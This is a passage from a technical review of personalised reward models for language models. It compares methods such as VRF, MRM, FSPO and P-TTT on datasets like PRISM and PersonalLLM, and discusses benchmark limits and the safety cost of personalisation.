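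VRF also changes the ranking loss. It replaces the score gap μ with μ / √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is the variance of the separate features' gaps, weighted by the user's weights. Suppose a user gives equal weight to two features, with gaps of 3 and −1. The average gap is 1 and the variance is 4, so the loss uses 0.62 instead of 1, and the probability drops from 0.73 to 0.65. The adjustment never changes which response has the higher score, but it makes the model less confident and weakens the effect on training of pairs where the features' gaps differ widely.

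VRF had the highest accuracy in all of Lee and colleagues' main tests. For new users, it reached 95.1% on PersonalLLM, 62.4% on the Reddit summaries and 61.6% on PRISM. The ordinary reward model scored 90.5%, 60.4% and 60.2%, so the gain was much larger for simulated users than for real people. When trained with the ordinary ranking loss, VRF scored 58.1% on PRISM, lower than the reward model without personalisation.

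The improvement in calibration was clearer. On PRISM, the calibration error fell from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7. On the Reddit summaries, it fell from 13.5 to 7.6 with 100 comparisons per training user but rose slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2, with 150. The comparison included only VRF and the ordinary model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from representing uncertainty and how much from personalisation in general.

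VRF's measure of uncertainty also has a weakness, because combining two estimates always reduces the standard deviation, even if they contradict each other. Estimates of +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, combine to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.35. A user who gives conflicting answers can therefore look better understood than one who answered once. The network could avoid this only by giving conflicting comparisons large standard deviations in the first place, although it processes each one separately. This sometimes seems to happen. Of two PRISM users with 10 comparisons each, the one whose choices were spread over five styles had a higher uncertainty than the one who kept mostly to two.

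### Whether tastes fit in a small space

All these methods assume that a few features can describe everyone's taste. Success with simulated users is weak evidence for this assumption. PersonalLLM simulates each user's preferences as a weighted sum of ten reward models' scores, and Barreto and colleagues simulate theirs as combinations of 13 likes and dislikes, so a linear model suits both by design.

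Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou provide the best direct evidence in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025). They asked GPT-4o to infer the reasons for each of 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, then to group the resulting 4,469 different labels into 230 categories. They kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the data, and these covered more than 89% of the labels. Clarity appeared in 48% of choices, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%.

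The team then asked 50 people to pick from several reasons why someone else had preferred a response. They selected GPT-4o's original reason about 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" only 8.35% of the time. GPT-4o's reasons were therefore at least plausible to people, though nobody asked the original users why they made their choices.

A short list of reasons may explain most choices without explaining how people differ. Nearly everyone wants clear and accurate answers, so the most common categories are largely general preferences. The 1% threshold also discarded 209 of the 230 categories, and unusual tastes are most likely to be among those. Vodrahalli and colleagues leave fitting weights for individual users to future work.

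They also found that preferences vary with the topic. Humour hardly mattered in questions about computer science but was much more important in the arts. A single weight on humour can't describe a user who wants jokes in a poem but not in a bug report, unless the humour feature itself depends on the prompt.

Other experiments have worked best with few features. With 40 comparisons per user, PReF improved little beyond six features, and VRF did best with 8 or 12, depending on the dataset. But fitting a weight for each extra feature takes more data, so these numbers partly reflect the shortage of comparisons and don't show that human taste has only 6 or 12 dimensions.

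The hardest case is a user whose taste no feature captures. Suppose someone likes explanations that use cooking metaphors, and two responses differ only in that respect. Their features are identical, so d is zero and the model gives each response a probability of 0.5, whatever the weights. The gradient is also zero, so the model learns nothing from the user's choice. If the responses with cooking metaphors are also longer, the model will learn that the user likes long answers, and more comparisons of the same kind will reinforce this mistake.

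Such users are easy to miss. If one person in 200 has a certain taste, a sample of 20 raters, as in the Reddit experiments, has a 90% chance of including nobody who shares it. With the 643 training users that Bose and colleagues took from PRISM, the chance is about 4%. But even if the sample included three or four such people, they would have little influence on features that training adjusts to suit the average user. Average accuracy on new users wouldn't reveal the problem.

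Robotics researchers have known about this problem for years, since their linear rewards long relied on hand-chosen features. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes a finite set of features as a truncation of the space of possible rewards. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) argues that a robot shouldn't be restricted to its known features when a person's corrections match none of them.

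A developer could look for such users by holding back some of each user's comparisons for testing. If accuracy on these stays near 50% as a user answers more questions, a feature may be missing, although careless answers would give the same result. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) proposes learning extra nonlinear features from people's choices along with the weights. For a language model, however, learning a new feature from one user's comparisons would again mean fitting many parameters to very little data.

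## Training a reward model to adapt quickly

The first training stage of a shared-feature model usually lowers the average loss over the training users, but the model with the lowest average loss doesn't always learn the most from a new user's first few comparisons. Meta-learning makes fast adaptation the goal of training. Each training user serves as a practice case. The model adapts to some of the user's comparisons, and training then lowers its loss on the others.

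Suppose half of all users like formal responses, the other half dislike them, and one reward feature measures formality. Before adaptation, the best shared weight on that feature is 0, and the average loss is 0.69 whatever the feature's scale. A user then prefers a formal response to a casual one, and the model takes a gradient step of size 1. If the two responses differ by 0.5 on the feature, the weight becomes 0.25, and the predicted probability that this user will prefer the formal response in a similar pair is only 0.53. If they differ by 2, the weight becomes 1 and the probability 0.88. Training on the loss after adaptation therefore favours the larger scale, while training on the average loss before adaptation gives it no advantage and might even remove the feature.

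### The inner and outer updates

*One Adapts to Any*, published in January 2026, introduces a method called Meta Reward Modeling (MRM). It follows model-agnostic meta-learning, a general technique from 2017 that looks for starting weights from which a few gradient steps produce a good model for a new task. As in other shared-feature models, MRM's score is a weighted sum of features, and adaptation changes only the user weights. Training repeats four steps:

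1. Pick two training users, and set aside 10% of each user's pairs for adaptation and 90% for checking the result.
2. For each user, start from the shared weights w₀ and take one gradient step on the ranking loss for the adaptation pairs: w_u = w₀ − α∇L_adapt(w₀). This is the inner update.
3. Calculate the ranking loss of the adapted weights w_u on the user's other pairs.
4. Change w₀ and the shared features to reduce that loss. This is the outer update.

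Adapting the model to a new user requires only the inner update. The outer update takes more computation than ordinary training because it has to account for how a change in w₀ or the features would have altered the result of the inner update.

MRM uses two features because adding more brought no clear improvement. Multiplying both of a user's weights by the same positive number never changes which response scores higher, so the weights affect preference accuracy only through their direction, which a single number can describe.

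The adaptation may be even coarser than that. The team used the Adam optimiser for both updates, and Adam's first step moves each weight by almost exactly the learning rate, however large the gradient is. If the optimiser starts afresh for each user, one step from w₀ moves each of the two weights either up or down by that amount, so the user's comparisons would only select one of four reward models. The published equations show a plain gradient step, which would allow finer differences.

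### Giving more weight to hard users

MRM also gives more weight in the outer update to users whose loss stays high after adaptation. It multiplies each user's loss L by

σ((L − τ) / γ)

where τ is the median loss of the users in the current batch and γ, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the weight changes. If two users have losses of 0.5 and 0.9, the median is 0.7 and their weights are 0.40 and 0.60. In the main experiments each batch contains only two users, so a "hard" user is simply the harder of the two.

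A high loss can mean that a user has unusual tastes or that they answer inconsistently. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two, although the model can learn only from users with unusual tastes. In one test, when the team focused on the 10% of users with the highest loss instead of the highest half, overall accuracy fell and accuracy for the worst-served users did not improve.

### Accuracy for new users

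The experiments used data from 1,287 people in PRISM and the 40 annotators of the Reddit summaries. The team trained on half of the users, treated the other half as new users, and repeated each experiment with 20 random splits. On Reddit, each training user contributed 100 or 150 pairs, and each new user contributed 50 for adaptation. On PRISM, the team used all of each participant's conversations and reserved half of them for testing.

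MRM takes as input the hidden states of Skywork-Reward, an existing general reward model. It therefore keeps the general stage and, before adapting to the user, adds a stage that trains the model to adapt quickly. The table shows percentage accuracy for new users.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 pairs per training user | Reddit, 150 pairs per training user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward V1, no further training | 59.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
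| Ordinary reward model | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| MRM with Skywork-Reward V1 | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| MRM with Skywork-Reward V2 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.8 |

Ordinary reward-model training on the training users' pooled judgments raised Skywork-Reward's accuracy by about 5 points. With the same version of Skywork-Reward, MRM added another 0.7 to 1.3 points. In the paper's main comparison, MRM used the newer V2 while most competing methods used V1, so part of MRM's lead comes from the better starting model.

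LoRe scored below the ordinary reward model on PRISM, as it had when Lee and colleagues reran it. Two independent teams have failed to reproduce the 10-point gain on PRISM that LoRe's developers reported.

The team also varied the number of examples from each new user, but published the results only as curves, without a table of values. Accuracy rose steadily for every method, and MRM stayed ahead throughout. The paper describes MRM's lead as especially clear with very little feedback, whereas LoRe improved noticeably only with more examples.

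MRM's gain on PRISM comes mostly from meta-learning. Fitting each user's weights without it lowered accuracy for new users from 64.9% to 63.1%, which is worse than not personalising at all. Removing the extra weight on hard users lowered accuracy only to 64.5%, a drop about as large as the variation between random divisions.

The model's accuracy averaged 37.9% for the worst-served 10% of new PRISM users, 43.9% for the worst 20% and 53.2% for the worst half. Noise alone could produce these numbers, even the 37.9%, which might otherwise suggest that the model gets some users' tastes backwards. If every user had 10 test pairs and the model's true accuracy were 65% for everyone, chance would produce averages of about 37%, 44% and 53%. The Reddit annotators have enough test pairs to identify those who really are hard to predict, but there are only 40 annotators, so the worst tenth is at most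 four people.

### Past comparisons as input

A language model can also adapt to a user through in-context learning, which doesn't change any weights. The developer puts the user's past comparisons in the input, before the new prompt and response, and the model infers the user's preferences from them. Training can follow the same pattern as in MRM, using some of each user's comparisons as context and others to calculate the loss. Processing the context replaces the inner update, and the outer update changes the whole network.

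Including a user's full history lengthens every input, so some methods summarise it. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) has a language model reason about why a user made each choice, then write a short persona. The input then contains the persona and a few informative past comparisons. The MRM team tested this method with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Prompting alone reached 63.4% on new PRISM users, below the ordinary reward model. Fine-tuning raised that to 64.5%, the best result on PRISM apart from MRM's.

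Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, applied meta-learning to a language model that writes answers. Their method, few-shot preference optimisation, gives Llama 3.2 3B several of a user's comparisons along with a new prompt. The model first learns to imitate the response that the user preferred, then trains on this loss:

(h − 1/(2β))²

Here h is the change in the preferred response's log-probability from training, minus the change in the rejected response's. With the recommended β of 0.005, the target for h is 100. DPO's loss keeps falling as h increases, while this loss penalises values of h above or below the target.

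Real comparisons from thousands of people would have been expensive, so Singh and colleagues generated more than a million synthetic ones. For their general question-answering task, they created 1,500 personas, and GPT-4o chose the response each persona would prefer. At first, its choices were inconsistent when a persona lacked relevant details. If a persona didn't mention diet, for example, GPT-4o might choose vegan cake in one pair and a steakhouse in another. To fix this, whenever the persona left a choice open, GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a detail to the persona that would lead to the same choice next time. This reduced the uncertainty of its labels from 0.64 to 0.13, on a scale where a coin toss has 0.69.

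The next table shows how often GPT-4o, which knew the true persona, preferred each method's answers to those of the original Llama model.

| Method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Comparisons in the prompt, no training | 63.2 |
| Preference training without personal context | 72.4 |
| FSPO, 8 comparisons | 82.6 |
| FSPO, which first writes a description of the user | 90.3 |
| Original model with the true persona in the prompt | 90.9 |

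Much of the improvement didn't depend on knowing the user, since a model trained on preferences without personal context already won 72.4% of the time. FSPO's win rate was 65.7% with one comparison, 69.3% with two and 72.1% with four, so it needed more than four comparisons to beat that model. Having the model write a description of the user helped almost as much as giving it the true persona. The model learned to write these descriptions from pairs of descriptions, where the preferred one was closer to the persona behind the user's choices.

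Singh and colleagues then tested the model with 50 people. Each participant made 9 comparisons to show their preferences and judged answers to 11 more questions. Participants preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on varied responses 72.3% of the time. The team kept the answers similar in length, formatting and number of viewpoints, so these are unlikely to explain the result.

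The human study shows that training on synthetic users can produce answers that real people prefer. It doesn't show how much of that preference comes from personalisation, because it left out the model that had preference training but no personal context. In the synthetic test, that model beat the original model more often than FSPO did with real people. Comparing FSPO with it directly would have shown how much the nine personal comparisons helped.

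FSPO can also score responses, because h compares the two in a pair. Singh and colleagues report 82.8% accuracy on PRISM for unseen users, against 61.7% for preference training without personal context. This gain of 21 points is far larger than MRM's 0.7 on the same dataset. The paper doesn't describe how the data was split into context and test pairs, which matters a great deal. If both came from the same conversations, for example, the context could reveal what the user thought of the responses in the test pair.

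### Whether models use the preferences in the context

A model can do well in meta-training without learning to adapt, because it can memorise its training cases or find shortcuts that work only for them. *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) describes this as a well-known risk and reports that its attempt to learn prompts that would help new users failed in this way.

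*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests for such shortcuts in reward models that read past comparisons. The researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the context and left all the text unchanged. They kept only cases in which the new labels implied the opposite preference for the test pair. A model that had learned the user's taste from the labels should have reversed its prediction, but on average the models did so in only 14% of the cases they had originally predicted correctly.

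The models did use the context. On UF-P-2, a dataset with two simulated users, context raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's training accuracy from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on test pairs was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model relied on clues such as which questions the user had asked before. Explicitly telling the model to pay attention to the labels raised test accuracy by 0.6 points on UF-P-2 but lowered it by 1.7 points on UF-P-4, which has four simulated users.

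These models had at most 1 billion parameters, and larger ones may use labels better. But a related test gave a similar result for several kinds of personalised reward model. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared methods for selecting the best of 64 generated texts on datasets of Amazon, Yelp and Google reviews. Giving each user someone else's fitted weights or context changed the quality of the selected texts by at most 0.0008 in ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference text. On those datasets, the trained methods, which included LoRe, PReF and the paper's own ranking model, made practically no use of differences between users' preferences.

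### Updating the model at test time

Wang and colleagues' alternative stores the comparisons in the model's weights before it scores anything new. They call it preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT). In every sixth layer, it changes one weight matrix, W, which turns a list of internal values, k, into the output of that part of the layer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the user's past prompts and responses through the model. In each adapted layer, record k at the last token of every response.
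2. For each past pair, replace W with W + η v (k_good − k_bad)ᵀ. The step size η is 0.5, and v is a list of numbers calculated from the reward head's weights.
3. Score new responses with the changed matrices, applied only at the last token. The past comparisons no longer need to be in the input.
4. During training, calculate the ranking loss on another pair from the same user and update the shared weights, so that the model learns to make good use of the changes in step 2. For a new user, skip this step.

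For a new response with internal values k, the change adds η v ((k_good − k_bad) · k) to the layer's output. If k's product with the preferred response's values is 0.8 and with the rejected response's values is 0.3, then with η = 0.5 the output moves by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.25 times v. Because v comes from the reward head, moving the output in that direction tends to raise the score. The change therefore tends to raise the scores of new responses that resemble the preferred response more than the rejected one, and to lower the scores of those closer to the rejected one.

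Swapping the labels changes the sign of the whole update. Wang and colleagues prove that this exactly reverses the update's effect on the reward gap between two new responses in a model with a single adapted layer. The prediction may stay the same if the shared model already strongly favoured one of them. In the label-swapping test, P-TTT reversed its predictions 78% of the time, compared with 14% for the context-based method.

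The table shows percentage accuracy with four past comparisons per user, for reward models built on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. PersonalLLM simulates 120 users, 20 of whom didn't appear in training.

| Model | Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Ordinary reward model | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| 0.5B | Context | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| 0.5B | MRM | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
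| 0.5B | P-TTT | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |
| 1B | Ordinary reward model | 49.9 | 58.5 | 50.0 |
| 1B | Context | 51.9 | 60.1 | 56.0 |
| 1B | MRM | 70.7 | 62.3 | 57.4 |
| 1B | P-TTT | 74.5 | 64.6 | 62.5 |

P-TTT beat context by about 22 points on UF-P-2, 4 on UF-P-4 and 6 to 10 on PersonalLLM. It also beat MRM in every test, by 2 to 6 points. When the team updated the model using next-token prediction instead of an objective based on the user's preferred responses, accuracy on UF-P-2 fell to 50.1%.

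None of these tests used real people. In UF-P-2, one simulated user always prefers the response rated more helpful, and the other always prefers the one rated more honest. Both users appear in training, so the model only has to work out which of the two it is dealing with. PersonalLLM is the only dataset with new users, but Wang and colleagues report a single accuracy for new and familiar users together. The results show that P-TTT makes much better use of preference labels than putting them in context does, but they provide little evidence of how well it adapts to an unfamiliar person.

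The update may also need adjusting for longer histories. Unlike gradient steps on the ranking loss, P-TTT changes W as much for a pair the model already predicts correctly as for one it gets wrong. If 50 comparisons all pointed the same way, they would change W more than 12 times as much as 4 would, and the experiments used at most 4.

### What each method costs

P-TTT took 2.4 to 4.7 seconds to process 32 test cases, or about 0.08 to 0.15 seconds per case, including the time to adapt to each user's four comparisons. It was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting the comparisons in the context, and 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning the whole reward model for three steps. A formula gives the update directly, so P-TTT avoids the backward pass that fine-tuning needs.

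It can also need little storage. Every comparison changes W along the same v, which all users share, so a developer can store the sum of a user's (k_good − k_bad) lists instead of a separate copy of W. That sum is a few thousand numbers for each adapted layer, however many comparisons the user has made.

| | Comparisons per user in the tests | Work to adapt | Stored for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
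| MRM | 50 on Reddit, fewer on PRISM | One gradient step on two weights | Two numbers |
| Context | 4 in Wang and colleagues' tests, up to 9 for FSPO | None, but every input is longer | The comparisons or a description |
| P-TTT | 4 | One pass through the comparisons | One list of numbers per adapted layer |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 4 | Three gradient steps on all weights | A full copy of the model |

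The tests used different users and tasks, so the numbers of comparisons are not minimum requirements. All the meta-learning methods also need data from many other users beforehand. MRM was trained on as few as 2,000 pairs from 20 Reddit annotators, while FSPO's question-answering task used about 362,000 synthetic examples for training and development.

The variational method of Lee and colleagues takes a user's comparisons as input without further training, as the in-context approach does, but it also produces user weights that the developer can reuse, as MRM does.

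MRM's adaptation to a user is as easy to undo as that of other shared-feature models. The developer can also undo adaptation through context by leaving out the user's history, and P-TTT's adaptation by removing the change to W. Fine-tuning the whole model can be undone only if the developer keeps the original. FSPO and P-TTT may already have lost general ability before any new user arrives, because their practice stage retrains the whole network on users' comparisons. MRM doesn't cause this loss in the underlying Skywork-Reward model, since it only uses that model's hidden states.

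An adapted model can still do badly on general pairs while the adaptation is in use. None of the three main papers tests general ability or safety after adaptation, so they can't show how large a personalisation tax comes with their gains. *One Adapts to Any* acknowledges that MRM does nothing to enforce shared safety limits, and proposes either adding a penalty during meta-training or filtering the responses with a separate safety model.

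## Testing on general and personal preferences together

A reward model adapted to one user should be tested for preference accuracy on both that user's pairs and general pairs. Adaptation can raise accuracy on the user's pairs while lowering it on general pairs, so if a paper reports only one score, readers can't infer the other.

Two hypothetical reward models illustrate the problem. They start from the same general reward model and adapt to the same user by different methods.

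| | General pairs | The user's pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before adaptation | 75% | 60% | 67.5% |
| Model A, after adaptation | 74% | 66% | 70% |
| Model B, after adaptation | 60% | 80% | 70% |

Model B scores 14 points higher than model A on the user's pairs but gets 15 more of every hundred general pairs wrong, so their averages are about the same. The extra errors may be acceptable on matters of taste, but not on pairs where one response explains how to hurt somebody. The general score therefore has to be broken down by type of question.

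### The usual general test and its successor

The usual test of general preferences has been *RewardBench* (2024), a set of prompts that each have a chosen and a rejected response. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), it has 2,985 prompts in four groups: ordinary chat, hard chat, reasoning and safety. The reasoning pairs include correct and faulty versions of the same program. The safety pairs include requests that a model should refuse and others that it shouldn't. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* also reports that, among the best reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when developers used them to train a language model.

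*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the test with a harder one built on new prompts from people. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it on average, and the paper reports that its scores correlate highly with later results in use. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which used both versions, describes the new one as having 1,865 cases in six groups, nearly all with one good response and three bad ones. Guessing would get 25% with four responses instead of 50% with two, so some of the 20-point drop may come from the format.

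### How much the users disagree

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, come closest to a full test of both general and personal preferences. They compared eight methods on three datasets and used the original RewardBench as the general test.

The users in P-SOUPS are simulated. Each has a fixed preference about a response's expertise, informativeness and style, with two opposite settings for each. Reddit TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts judged by real annotators, and the team kept the five annotators with the most labels. PersonalLLM also simulates its users, using an existing reward model to make each user's choices. Dong and colleagues used eight of these simulated users.

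Before training anything, they measured how much the users in each dataset disagree:

| | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% oppose the majority | Accuracy of the majority vote, by user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

The last column shows how often the majority's choice on a pair matches each user's own. In P-SOUPS it is barely better than chance for any user, so no shared score could predict every user's choices well. The Reddit annotators all stay fairly close to the majority. In PersonalLLM most users agree with the majority most of the time, but one disagrees on two pairs out of three. Dong and colleagues call anyone below 50% a minority user.

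They also consider consistency, which is how reliably a person would make the same choice again. Simulated users are perfectly consistent by construction. The Reddit annotators' consistency is unknown, but the team guesses that people rarely score above 0.9, since survey researchers accept a reliability of 0.7 to 0.9.

Disagreement and consistency determine what the team calls the room for personalisation. This is the gap between a shared reward model's accuracy and the highest accuracy that the user's consistency allows. Suppose someone has a settled preference on every pair but picks the other response by mistake 10% of the time. Even a perfect model of this person would match only 90% of their recorded choices. If a shared model matches 70%, the room for personalisation is 20 percentage points rather than 30.

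On the Reddit data, the team's shared reward model reached 64% accuracy, although a perfect prediction of the majority vote would have scored at least 81% for every annotator. That 81% is slightly inflated because the vote includes the annotator's own choice. Most of the model's errors therefore had nothing to do with individual taste. Improving how well the model rated summaries in general would have helped all five annotators more than personalisation could.

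PRISM and the UF-P sets, which were used to test other methods, also have limits. Dong and colleagues left out PRISM because they consider it too small for modelling individuals. Wang and colleagues describe UF-P-2 as having one user who judges responses by helpfulness and another by honesty, and UF-P-4 as adding one who judges by instruction-following and another by truthfulness. Most people want all four qualities, so the UF-P sets test whether a model can identify which one a user puts first, and barely test personal taste.

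### Eight methods on three datasets

Two of the eight methods don't personalise. The table gives preference accuracy in per cent after training on the largest sets, which had 100,000 pairs for PersonalLLM, 35,000 for Reddit and 50,000 for P-SOUPS.

| Method | What it does with the user's data | PersonalLLM | Reddit TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model | Nothing | 62 | 65 | 51 |
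| Pooled reward model | Trains on everyone's pairs together | 74 | 64 | 49 |
| Conditional reward model | Adds the user's ID to the prompt | 72 | 61 | 50 |
| Retrieval | Shows a language model the user's three most similar past pairs | 51 | 49 | 48 |
| Variational preference learning | Compresses the user's pairs into a hidden variable | 74 | 64 | 62 |
| Group preference optimisation (GPO) | Feeds past pairs to a small meta-trained network | 81 | 59 | 51 |
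| One reward model per user | Trains only on that user's pairs | 86 | 62 | 80 |
| Joint model | Learns a list of numbers for each user along with the reward model | 88 | 68 | 86 |

The joint model is the 2024 method of Li and colleagues. Its loss has a personal part and a general part,

−α log σ(gap for this user) − (1 − α) log σ(gap for a generic user)

so each pair trains both the user's own scores and a shared set of scores.

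Dong and colleagues report differences of up to 36% between methods when users strongly disagree. The largest gap, on P-SOUPS, was between the joint model and the conditional model, which did no better than guessing even though it was given the user's identity. On the Reddit data, which left little room for personalisation, all methods except retrieval scored within nine points of each other. Only the joint model did clearly better there than the general reward model with no further training.

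Training a separate reward model for each user was a strong baseline. The joint model beat it by 2 points on PersonalLLM and by 6 on each of the other datasets, which is the team's "up to 6%" gain from learning across users. But the gain on P-SOUPS depended on plenty of data. With 1,000 training pairs, the separate models reached 74% and the joint model only 55%. Learning across users helps when their preferences overlap, and the P-SOUPS users were designed to contradict each other.

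The averages also don't show how well each method worked for the minority user in PersonalLLM. In the team's results for each user, the pooled model scored 35% for this person, well below chance, because it had learned the majority's preferences. The separate model scored 71%. The joint model scored only 57%, although it averaged 88% for the other seven users, against 82% for the separate models. GPO scored highest for the minority user, at 81%, but only 46% and 49% for two others. A developer who chose by average accuracy would pick the joint model, which was 14 points less accurate for the minority user than the separate model.

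### Thirty, one hundred and three hundred pairs from a new user

These results are for users whose data the models had trained on. Dong and colleagues ran a separate test for new users on PersonalLLM, with 30, 100 or 300 pairs from each.

| Method | 30 pairs | 100 pairs | 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model, unchanged | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Reward model of the most similar known user | 73 | 74 | 75 |
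| Pooled reward model, fine-tuned on the new pairs | 71 | 73 | 72 |
| GPO | 83 | 85 | 85 |
| Separate reward model with the full dataset | 85 | 85 | 85 |

The third row tests a small version of staged training, which never did better than leaving the model unchanged. The differences of one to three points may be noise, since the team gives no error bars. Still, there is no sign of a gain even with 300 pairs, though this is far fewer than the nearly 50,000 used in the customised stage of 2023.

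One failed training setup doesn't rule out the approach. The team made a single pass over the new pairs, which is very little training when there are only 30 of them, and a different learning rate might have worked. GPO came within two points of the full-data ceiling using the same 30 pairs, so they contained enough information. The difference is that GPO had already trained on other users. Its task may also have been easy, because PersonalLLM can create new users by blending the reward models behind the known ones. If these new users were created that way, GPO had already trained on some form of all their preferences.

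### The personalisation tax

A personalisation tax is the general ability or safety that a model loses by adapting to a user. To measure it, Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, trained it further on each dataset, and ran RewardBench before and after. Staged schemes train in the same order. The numbers are percentages.

| Further training | Users' own pairs | Safety | Reasoning | Chat | Hard chat |
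|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92 | 84 | 96 | 60 |
| PersonalLLM, one model per user | 62 → 77 | 88 | 83 | 94 | 55 |
| PersonalLLM, pooled | 62 → 73 | 83 | 75 | 91 | 47 |
| Reddit TL;DR, one model per user | 65 → 65 | 93 | 84 | 97 | 62 |
| Reddit TL;DR, pooled | 65 → 63 | 87 | 83 | 95 | 58 |
| P-SOUPS, one model per user | 51 → 66 | 82 | 77 | 76 | 58 |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 51 → 49 | 70 | 58 | 65 | 49 |

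On the Reddit data, personalisation neither improved predictions of users' preferences nor worsened results on the general test. On the two simulated datasets, the separate models became better at predicting their users' preferences but did worse on the general test.

Dong and colleagues report a loss of up to 20% on safety and reasoning, but their table doesn't support attributing a loss that large to personalisation. When each P-SOUPS user had a separate model, safety fell by 10 points, reasoning by 7 and ordinary chat by 20. Safety fell by more than 20 points only in the pooled and conditional models, neither of which had learned to predict the users' preferences at all. The conditional model also lost 30 points on reasoning.

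In every column and on all three datasets, the separate models kept more of their accuracy on general preferences than the pooled model. The loss therefore seems to come from further training on this kind of data, and contradictory labels seem to make it worse. Fitting those labels may disrupt what the pooled model had already learned. Each separate model may also have trained on fewer pairs, which would limit forgetting.

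A P-SOUPS user who wants less informative answers should disagree with many of RewardBench's chat labels, so part of the 20-point drop in chat could come from models correctly learning that preference and being marked wrong for it. This doesn't explain the drop in reasoning, because a preference about style doesn't make a faulty program better than a correct one. The 10-point drop in safety could mean that the models became more willing to accept harmful answers or that they came to prefer refusals of harmless requests, and the published score combines the two.

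The table covers only three of the eight methods, so the tax on the joint model and on GPO is unknown. It also averages over users, so it can't show whether the minority user's model lost more than the others. The separate P-SOUPS models reached 66% when they started from the general reward model, but in the main experiments, separate models built directly on LLaMA-2-7B reached 74% with as few as 1,000 pairs. The two experiments may have used different settings, but if they didn't, the general stage made these unusual preferences harder to learn.

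Personalisation also seems to make language models that write answers less accurate and less safe. In *PrefDisco* (2025), accuracy was 65.2% without personalisation, 61.8% when the models were given the user's preferences and 60.1% when they had to discover them. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025) reports that when models took preferences into account, even the strongest ones tested failed on 5% of the questions they had answered correctly before, and some small models failed on more than 20%. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that dialogue agents with a memory of the user complied with harmful requests more often in most categories, even when the memories were harmless. Safety fell most in the agents that stored the most detailed memories.

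### A benchmark of what each user asked for

RewardBench tests only general preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests personal ones, using pairs of responses intended to differ only in how well they fit the user's wishes.

The benchmark takes its questions from LaMP-QA, a dataset in which each question comes with the asker's earlier questions and a list of points the asker wanted the answer to cover. Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that covered the listed points and one that deliberately avoided them. The benchmark has 2,830 of these pairs, each answering a different user's question about the arts, lifestyle or society.

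Five annotators then rated every answer from 1 to 5. If they criticised an answer, the model rewrote it using their comments. It did this for 156 questions in the first round and 26 in the second. On the user's points, the chosen answers' average ratings ranged from 4.84 to 4.93 across the three fields, and the rejected answers' from 1.44 to 1.49.

The ratings don't quite support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the two answers are equally good in general and differ only in how well they suit the user. The rejected answers scored above 4 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but 0.27 to 0.67 points below the chosen ones on each measure in all three fields. This gap is hard to avoid, since an answer that leaves out what the user wanted to know is less helpful. Because of it, a reward model can get some pairs right by judging general quality.

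The highest accuracy was 75.94%, which Gemini-3-Flash reached on the lifestyle questions. It scored 72.36% on the arts and 75.51% on society, and it may have had an advantage because it had written the answers. Ma and colleagues take these scores as evidence that reward models struggle with personalisation, but the models received no information about the user in the main test, so the scores measure how well a model can guess a person's wishes from the question alone. When Gemini-3-Flash also received the list of points, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%.

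Reward models gained little from the user's history. Putting the earlier questions directly into the input lowered the accuracy of existing models. Training a second model to guess the user's points from the history, and passing those to the reward model, restored the original accuracy and often slightly exceeded it. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned five kinds of reward model on other people's comparisons. Adding a description of the user helped in 12 of 15 cases with an 8-billion-parameter base, but in only 5 with a 3-billion-parameter base. The best result with a description was 70.5%, slightly lower than the 71.2% that an ordinary 3-billion-parameter reward model reached without one.

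Each person in the benchmark asks only one test question, and the history contains no choices between responses. The benchmark therefore can't show how well a method learns from a few comparisons, which is how most methods in this field learn.

### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts better answers

Ma and colleagues also tested whether reward models that score higher on their benchmark lead to better answers. They used each of six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and, separately, to supply the reward for training it with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. A larger language model then rated how well the answers covered the user's points, from 0 to 1. The average score without any reward model was 0.14.

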